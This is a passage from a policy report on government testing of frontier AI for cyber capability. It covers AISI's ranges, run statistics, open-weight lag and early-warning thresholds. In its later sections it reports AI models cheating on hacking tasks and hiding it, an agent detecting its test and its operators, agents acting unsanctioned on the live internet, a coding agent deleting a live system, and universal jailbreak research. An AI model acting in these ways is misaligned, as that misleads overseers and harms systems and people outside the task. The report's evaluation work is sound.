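Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives 0.355 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. Both versions could have a true success rate of 45%.

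Overlapping intervals don't prove that the versions are equally good, so it helps to test the difference directly. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

The newer version also completed 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system range that no model had solved before. This result makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

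Eighty runs would cost only about $13,000 at $168 each, AISI's median for a newer model on a harder range, though Mythos Preview may have cost more to run. Time is probably a tighter limit than money when a developer is about to release a model. AISI has since published a free tool, optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

Small changes in a count mean even less. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's May post gave the figure as 3 of 10. A unit that revises a published count should say whether it ran the test again or corrected a mistake.

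### Scoring, review and the report

Software scores The Last Ones by recording which of the 32 milestones a model reaches. This gives more detail than a pass-or-fail score, because a run that ends at step 30 scores higher than one that ends at step 3. But the steps aren't equally hard, so a model that averages 22 steps is not necessarily twice as able as one that averages 11.

Some tests, such as those of medical advice, need a person or another AI model to grade the answers, and testers must check the grader too. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two separate runs solved it, a simple way to rule out a lucky success. Someone also needs to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did, because the model may have reached a milestone through a fault in the range.

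The unit should then show the developer a draft. The developer may notice that the testers used the wrong settings, or that a passage would help criminals. It can also say whether a newer version exists. That would have been useful with Mythos Preview, because AISI's April results were out of date by May. But the unit should set a short deadline, keep control of the conclusions and record every change the developer asks for. Otherwise the unit may face a dispute like the one over OpenAI's edits to the Hugging Face report.

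AISI's April report is a good template for the final step. It gives the number of runs and the token budget, lists the defences that the range lacked, and says that Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower. It adds that the model got stuck on the ordinary office systems there, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial ones. A unit should leave the solution to its range out of its own report, in case future models learn it in training.

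### Zero Energy

By December 2026 AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although in July it had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's comparison with open-weight models.

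The simulated company does sensitive research and keeps its office, management and research systems separate. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that the models were given only this objective, and that they designed experiments and built their own tools to reach it.

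| Model | Range | Runs completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 (May count) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
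| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

A dozen runs are enough to tell the models apart when the difference is this large. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been run only ten times and failed every time, its interval would be 0% to 28%, still far below the intervals of the two newer models.

The result is weaker evidence about real attacks. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the comparison between models is probably sound, but nobody knows whether the newer models would have solved the range as designed. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and no security team was responding to the attack. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test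 future models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

### Inspect, the shared software

AISI runs evaluations on Inspect, its own software, which it released for free in April 2024. Inspect connects a model to its tasks and tools, records what the model does and scores the result. If our health ministry wrote its hospital test in Inspect, it could run the same test on next year's model by changing little more than the model's name. The ministry would still have to build the copy of the hospital software.

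AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations to Inspect in November 2024, and tools for running AI agents in sandboxes (computing environments sealed off from other systems) in August 2025. Inspect Scout, another free tool, helps testers analyse transcripts. McFadyen and colleagues, two of whom also had posts at Oxford or Harvard, ran their main experiment in Inspect, using the same basic set-up for six models and five benchmarks.

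Common software makes it easier for another institute to repeat a test, but two teams that use Inspect can still get different scores if they choose different budgets or prompts.

### Testing Chinese open-weight models with CAISI

In their preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

The agencies had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison is a good guide to which country's models are more capable, but a poor one to which model is more useful to a criminal. A criminal can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model but has to get around those of a closed one.

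Anyone who doubts the result because CAISI also promotes American AI can download Kimi K3 and test it, given enough hardware.

The choice of test also matters. In a separate July study, the AI Security Institute tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks and on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months before Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder. A government that used only the narrow tasks would have overestimated how well DeepSeek V4-Pro could carry out a long attack by itself.

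### A result outside cyber

AISI tests more than hacking. In December 2025 it published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. To test how well a model's safeguards prevent misuse, its staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

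This is good news, with qualifications. The time needed to find a jailbreak depends on who is searching and what they already know, so the figure applies to AISI's experts and not to a typical criminal. AISI also found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection still varied between companies. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it in minutes, however long it took to find.

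### How tests go wrong

Testers can detect weak elicitation by plotting a model's score against the computing budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model could probably have done better with a larger one.

When the best models score near the maximum on a test, the test is saturated and can hide large differences between them. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking partly because many of the benchmarks they used were close to saturated. Others had used results from an earlier version of the model, and that version was close to GPT-5.5.

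Models can solve harder tests quickly too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The 12 runs cost about $2,000 at the median price. Two engineers on AISI's Level 5 pay would earn about £90,000 in five months, so Zero Energy almost certainly cost far more to build than to run. A unit needs to start work on its next test well before models solve the current one.

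In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that cyber tests now probably need people who detect and counter the attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. A model's failure against an excellent security team doesn't show that a hospital with an average team is safe.

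Models may also detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that detects a government test might hide its abilities or behave unusually well. Testers can check for this by removing the clues, rerunning the task and seeing whether the score changes.

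AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, and each broke the rules in about 8% to 14% of runs without being told to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed cases. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating through training.

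Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs but cheats in one of those three, it has only two real successes. Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because the models in AISI's study often failed to admit cheating and rarely mentioned it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore need to check successful runs as carefully as failed ones, and should publish the score with and without the runs where the model cheated.

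Poor containment can harm people outside the test. In July 2026, agents in cyber tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which covered seven models and 122 runs, took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In October, AISI described changes to the security of its testing systems and said that work remained. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. Turning it off makes a test safer but less realistic, because a real attacker's model can look things up. A small unit should start with the internet off, and have someone watch for unexpected connections whenever a test needs it on.

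### What a state tester finds that others miss

Developers and private evaluators already knew much of what AISI's cyber tests have shown. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra its own "Critical" rating for cyber capability about two weeks before AISI published results supporting it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, had also found a sharp rise in ability. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat in its tests.

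Even so, independent confirmation of a company's claims is useful to a minister. A company may exaggerate a model's abilities to attract customers or play them down to avoid regulation, and AISI has neither incentive. It can also test rival companies' models under the same conditions, sometimes before release and without the models' safeguards.

Jailbreaks are the clearest case of AISI finding something developers had missed. Companies test their own safeguards, but AISI's staff got past the safeguards of every system they tried. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Academics and private testers find jailbreaks too, so this work doesn't strictly require a government.

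The NCSC's contribution would be harder to replace, because the agency knows how British organisations protect their networks. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. OpenAI could have run the same test, but it would have had much less basis for that judgement.

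## Tracking AI development from public data

A team with no early access to models and no test range can still learn a lot from public data. One or two analysts can estimate how much computing power went into a model, follow its test scores, and work out how long a capability stays with a few companies before it appears in a model anyone can download. That delay matters most to our health ministry, because criminals who attack hospitals can use a downloaded model without a company watching them.

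### Training compute and data centres

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The sum is easy when a developer discloses the details. Each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token of training text, two to produce an output and four to correct the parameters. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, disclosed that its open-weight model Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters at a time and that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens:

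Training compute = 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI gives the same figure. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the successor, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is a little over half the training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk.

Training compute is much harder to estimate for closed models. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) "speculative", and its table has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. Compute is also only a rough guide to ability. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index with about one-eleventh of the compute, if the estimates are right. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, so better training methods may explain part of the difference in compute.

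Data centres are easier to spot than training runs, because they show up in satellite photographs, planning applications and power contracts. Analysts can use a site's power supply to estimate how many chips it could run. But they can't tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. National totals, such as Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of the American and Chinese share, are therefore approximate.

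### Benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158, with an uncertainty range of 155 to 166. CAISI, the US unit, uses a similar method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves 91%.

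Two models can score about the same on one test and differ widely in a capability that a ministry cares about. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both scored at least 95% on CAISI's three school mathematics tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

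Developers may also have trained on public test questions. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 points on a public software engineering benchmark and by 38 on one that CAISI keeps private. The gap might be wider because the private test separates the models better. Even so, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6 on that test, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding.

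These comparisons are also one of the few ways the public still learns how CAISI rates American models.

### Research, money and use

Counting papers shows which fields are growing, but not whether the research works. *Measuring AI Development*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore proposes that governments combine paper counts with benchmark scores. CSET's software groups related papers, including preprints, and its analysts then check whether scores in the field are improving. CSET tried this on speaker recognition, image synthesis and re-identification (recognising the same person in different images). An earlier American intelligence programme, FUSE, tried from 2010 to 2017 to detect new technologies automatically from the full text of papers and patents.

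Both methods miss whatever developers keep secret. Patent data also lags, since patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after it is filed, and several generations of models may have come out by then.

Investment figures are quick to collect but easy to misread. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion in mid-July, according to CAISI. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, so the July valuation was about 620 times its annual revenue. The valuation reflects investors' hopes and is a poor guide to what Z.ai spent on research.

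National totals for AI investment also depend on what analysts count as AI, as Ray Perrault, one of the AI Index's creators, explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020). AI is a small part of the cost of a self-driving car, so an analyst who counts the whole investment as AI will get a much larger total than one who doesn't. Perrault also warned that people seeking public money have a reason to choose the figures that make their country look behind.

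Adoption is probably the hardest to measure from outside. In October 2026, Stanford HAI described new dashboards that track how AI adoption is changing employment. Analysts can also sometimes infer use from its effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that disclosures of software flaws had jumped after Anthropic announced Mythos, and took this as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. But people may also have searched harder because of the publicity, and the count excludes flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

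### What became of the private trackers

The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed seven trackers of AI development in 2023, six of them private. The forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Incident Database relied on contributions from the public, which reflect the contributors' biases. Individuals or small organisations ran other trackers and might not maintain them. Two of these, the *State of AI Report* and its Compute Index, were side projects of the investor Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair. Epoch AI had the most systematic data, on more than 500 models, but it could include only what developers disclosed or left enough evidence to estimate.

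At least three of the six private trackers were still active in 2026: the AI Index, the AI Incident Database and Epoch AI, which was hiring in July. The institute's worry that trackers might not survive was therefore only partly borne out. Its worry about disclosure has held up better, as the gaps in Epoch AI's compute figures show. Trackers can also measure something that stops mattering. The Compute Index counted Nvidia's A100 chips, but in 2026 CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on three newer types of chip.

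Governments now do some of this work themselves. AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it would become a regular publication. The report draws on two years of AISI's own tests, which a private tracker could not have seen. In those tests, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

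### AI Watch and the OECD

The seventh tracker in the survey was the European Commission's AI Watch. Its researchers compiled a yearly index and wrote case studies on topics including facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. They concluded that policymakers cannot judge what AI systems can do from benchmark scores alone.

AI Watch is better suited to industrial policy than to following frontier models. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited the 2021 edition of the AI Watch index, which came out in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The AI Office now follows frontier models for the Commission.

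The OECD's AI observatory covers more countries. Besides running an incident monitor, it tracks research papers, venture capital and skills in AI. A finance ministry can use these figures to compare its country with its neighbours, but they won't help a hospital prepare for the next model.

### Open-source intelligence

Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can lawfully see, such as shipping records. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rated only two as both easy to collect and highly informative: conversations that users post online, and work that goes far beyond what the task required. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience already collects posted conversations and has documented hundreds of incidents, but it can collect only what people choose to post.

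The paper's preferred signal is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run leading models, because an AI agent must contact one of them whenever it needs to reason. The paper claims that outsiders can monitor this traffic without special access, but also says that the cloud companies are the ones that can see it, so a ministry should assume it would need their help. An agent running entirely on its owner's computers would send no such traffic.

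Outsiders can see some failures but not what caused them. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Customers could see the outage, but they would have needed Amazon's records to learn that an AI agent had caused it.

### Calculating the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months for two leading open-weight models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

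The lag is the time between a model's release and that of the earlier model it matches. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released 131 days (4.3 months) earlier, on 5 February. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released 204 days earlier, on 24 November 2025.

Others have compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis and found the shortest lag.

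| Source | What the tests measured | Closed model matched | Its release | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
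| AISI | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

All five rows describe the same model, so the differences come from the choice of test. The two rows on general ability are almost three months apart.

AISI's headline range also leaves out its worst result. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, so it must lag there by more than the seven months between their releases.

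### Why Epoch AI's four months is a different number

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The day's lag is the time since that date.

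The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test for whether an open model has caught up. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored on 18 November. On the scores alone, it was at least five months behind, and that lag grows daily until a better open model comes out. But both scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher at least 5% of the time. If Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

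The lenient rule is safer for a ministry preparing for attacks, because it gives the earliest plausible date. A ministry deciding whether it could replace a closed model with an open one should use the stricter rule.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. This may be partly because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

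It's also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's 2025 figure comes from internal tests, and its 2026 figure from two models. Epoch AI's general estimate, by contrast, rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, at six to seven months. NIST estimated about four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A ministry could reasonably plan for a lag of four to seven months without assuming a trend.

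### What the lag means for a ministry

AISI describes the lag between closed models and their open equivalents as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed unusually large advances in cyber ability. Based on a lag of four to seven months, our ministry would have expected an open equivalent between August and November.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, so on that measure the open equivalent arrived at the early end of the range. It compared less well on longer attacks. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, while GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set.

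An open model can be dangerous without matching frontier models. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A hospital that installs updates a month late would give attackers another month to use such attacks against it.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a leading model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a closed model with a four-month lead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and one with a seven-month lead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

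Open models may make up for some of their shortcomings by being cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. AISI also warns that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release.

The ministry may learn of a capability well after the closed model that has it is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so by the same range an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI didn't announce until 1 December that the model had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Officials who first heard of the danger then had between one and four months to prepare for an open equivalent. If replacing a hospital's old software takes a year, the ministry has to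 begin before the closed model comes out to finish in time.

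## Scanning ahead and setting early-warning thresholds

A ministry that must start preparing before a dangerous model is released has to spend money based on a forecast. An early-warning threshold makes this easier to manage. It is a measured value, set in advance, that triggers a specified government action.

### From signals to scenarios

A horizon-scanning unit first collects signals, which are single observations that suggest something is changing. For example, AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had carried out original security research by themselves during the Zero Energy test. It had not seen a model do this before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An analyst would record the date, the source and the assumption that the signal weakens, here that models only use attack methods people have already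 worked out.

The analysts then sort the signals by how likely each development is and how large its effect would be. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, asked more than 500 people inside and outside government how likely each of 35 possible disruptions was, how much it would matter and when it might happen. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked in the top ten. A department can use such a list to decide what to study first, but that description is too vague for a health ministry to work out what to prepare for.

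It also helps to ask whether a development could be undone, because a ministry facing two equally likely and equally harmful developments should prepare for the irreversible one first. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) assesses the reversibility of 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting advanced AI development. He rates the growing influence of AI companies as reversible, the spread of chips to untracked sites as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

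The next step is to build scenarios, short descriptions of different futures that officials can use to test a plan. The UK Government Office for Science published five, set in 2030, in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). They vary five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how widely people use it. In one scenario AI disrupts the workforce, and in another it disappoints. The government issued the report as an annex to its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, so the scenarios reached the officials preparing for that meeting. This suggests the scenarios were used, but doesn't show that they changed any decisions.

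Our health ministry could build four scenarios from just two uncertainties: whether an open-weight model will be able to break into hospital networks within a year, and whether AI will help hospitals find their own flaws just as quickly. Offline backups of patient records would be useful in all four scenarios. An expensive contract for AI-based defence would be worth its price mainly in the two where AI helps defenders. The ministry can therefore buy the backups now and wait for more evidence before deciding on the contract.

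Some agencies scan for a single danger. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers current trends in AI-enabled threats and projects them to 2028. A small health ministry could use this work and have its own analysts focus on threats specific to hospitals.

### A proposal for American foresight centres

In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute proposed making CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats the two American centres of AI foresight.

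CAISI would get $50 million to $100 million a year and become, among other things, a "frontier analysis unit". AI companies would voluntarily send it confidential reports on how they expect the technology to develop. CAISI would help the intelligence agencies decide what intelligence to collect on rival countries' AI projects. Every quarter, it would send a report with a classified annex to the national security adviser, the Director of National Intelligence, cabinet secretaries and leading members of Congress. The bill now before Congress would authorise less than half of the $50 million.

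Less is known about the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced it in his 2025 reorganisation of the State Department, but the department kept the bureau's exact role quiet for most of a year, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Officials then said its job was to anticipate and respond to Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and terrorist groups using advanced technology as a weapon. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* lists its five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Anny Vu, a diplomat who recently headed the American mission in China, leads the bureau.

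The bureau is therefore mainly a national security office, and AI is one of several subjects it covers. The America First Policy Institute acknowledges that little is known about the bureau's present operations, but estimates that it is smaller than the State Department planned in 2021, when it was to have 80 staff and a $20.8 million budget. The institute wants Congress to establish the bureau in law and give it ways to send its warnings to other agencies, such as a regular report like CAISI's.

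The proposal has two weaknesses. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their expected progress, especially when they are raising money, so CAISI would need to record their predictions and check them later. The institute also wants horizon scanning to help the government remove regulations before they hinder the industry. This is a legitimate use of foresight, but a unit partly meant to speed up AI development may take too long to report reasons to slow it.

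The institute's main argument for foresight centres is that a small team could have predicted AI's demand for electricity years earlier by extending known trends. "Straight lines on graphs could have told us the future," it says. That may be true of electricity, but the institute chose the example after seeing how it turned out. In 2022 an analyst would have had many trends to choose from, and some of them have not continued in a straight line.

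### Asking forecasters and extending trends

A unit that wants probabilities has to ask precise questions, with a date and a source that will settle the answer. One example is "Will an open-weight model solve Zero Energy in a test published by AISI before 1 July 2027?" A question like "Will AI become dangerous to hospitals?" is useless because nobody could agree afterwards on the answer.

The unit puts the question to perhaps a dozen people with different backgrounds. Each answers alone, so that the most senior person's answer doesn't influence the others. They then read one another's reasons and may revise their answers, and the unit takes the median. When the date comes, the unit gives each forecaster a Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If the event happened, someone who said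 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and someone who said 20% scores 0.64. A person who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

A unit that has measurements can also extrapolate from them. AISI uses the time experts take on its narrow cyber tasks to work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, then fits a curve to the best models' results over time. In November 2025 it concluded that this length was doubling every 8 months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* published the same figure, for some areas, the following month. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

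The second estimate does not depend much on any one model. Leaving out a single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks and got 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included.

The choice of period matters more. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, timed ten professional security experts and found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An official could accurately quote either figure and reach quite different conclusions about how much time is left. The recent figure is the better guide to next year if whatever sped up progress continues. AISI warns that its own curve is "not a future prediction,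 nor a fixed law".

### A worked threshold

The figures for the ministry in this example are invented, but the doubling times are real estimates. Suppose the ministry needs 12 months to prepare its response, and needs the response in place when models can do cyber tasks that take an expert 20 hours. It must start when models can do tasks of this length:

Starting length = 20 hours / 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

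If task length doubles every 8 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.83, during the ministry's 12 months of preparation. To be ready when task length reaches 20 hours, the ministry must start preparing when it reaches 20 / 2.83 ≈ 7.1 hours. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the factor is 5.87 and the ministry must start at about 3.4 hours.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Start preparing when models can do |
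|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2019 | 8.6-hour tasks |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 7.1-hour tasks |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 4.6-hour tasks |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 3.4-hour tasks |
| 4 months | AISI's calculation from METR's software tasks | 2.5-hour tasks |

If the ministry plans for a doubling time of 8 months and the true figure is 4.7, it starts at 7.1 hours and has only seven months left, so the response is five months late. If it plans for 4.7 months and the true figure is 8, it starts at 3.4 hours and has more than 20 months, so the response is ready about eight months early. The ministry should plan with the shorter doubling time, because being early costs some money but being late could close hospitals.

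The 12 months of preparation should also allow for the time officials need to notice. If testing a new model and getting a minister's decision take three months, the total rises to 15 months, and the threshold at the faster rate falls from 3.4 hours to 2.2. A ministry that worries only about models criminals can download can wait longer. If open-weight models trail closed ones by at least four months, the threshold for a 12-month total rises to a closed model that manages 6.1-hour tasks.

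Actual progress comes in jumps. Suppose the best model today can do three-hour tasks, just under the 3.4-hour threshold, and the next one can do eight-hour tasks. At the 4.7-month rate, the ministry would then have about six months left. AISI found that such a jump can also come from a later version of the same model, without any new release. It is therefore safer to start when the next model seems likely to cross the threshold than to wait until one has crossed it.

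The ministry has to specify how it will measure task length, because the same model can manage longer tasks if it is allowed to fail more often. Lyptus Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of roughly three hours, but only half the time. AISI's figures use an 80% success rate and a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. If the ministry set a threshold of "3.4 hours" without a success rate and a token budget, people would disagree about whether a model had reached it.

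The threshold should also lie within the range that the test can measure. The longest task in AISI's narrow set would take an expert 12 hours, so the set can show roughly when models pass 3.4 or 7.1 hours, but it can't confirm that they have reached 20.

Thresholds based on training compute need more frequent revision. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A government that set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to catch a certain ability would need to lower it to between 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year. Because that range is so wide, a government that can test models directly should base its warnings on the tests.

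Each early-warning threshold needs an action attached to it and a person responsible for that action. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) is a transcript of a hearing held two days after Trump signed the June 2026 order on early model reviews. The chairman, Andy Ogles, said Congress would watch how the cybersecurity agency CISA turned early access to models into practical guidance and repairs for the operators of critical infrastructure. Those operators can't plan around the order's threshold because it is classified and they can't see how close a model is to it. Our ministry could plan around its own threshold.

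### How accurate the forecasts have been

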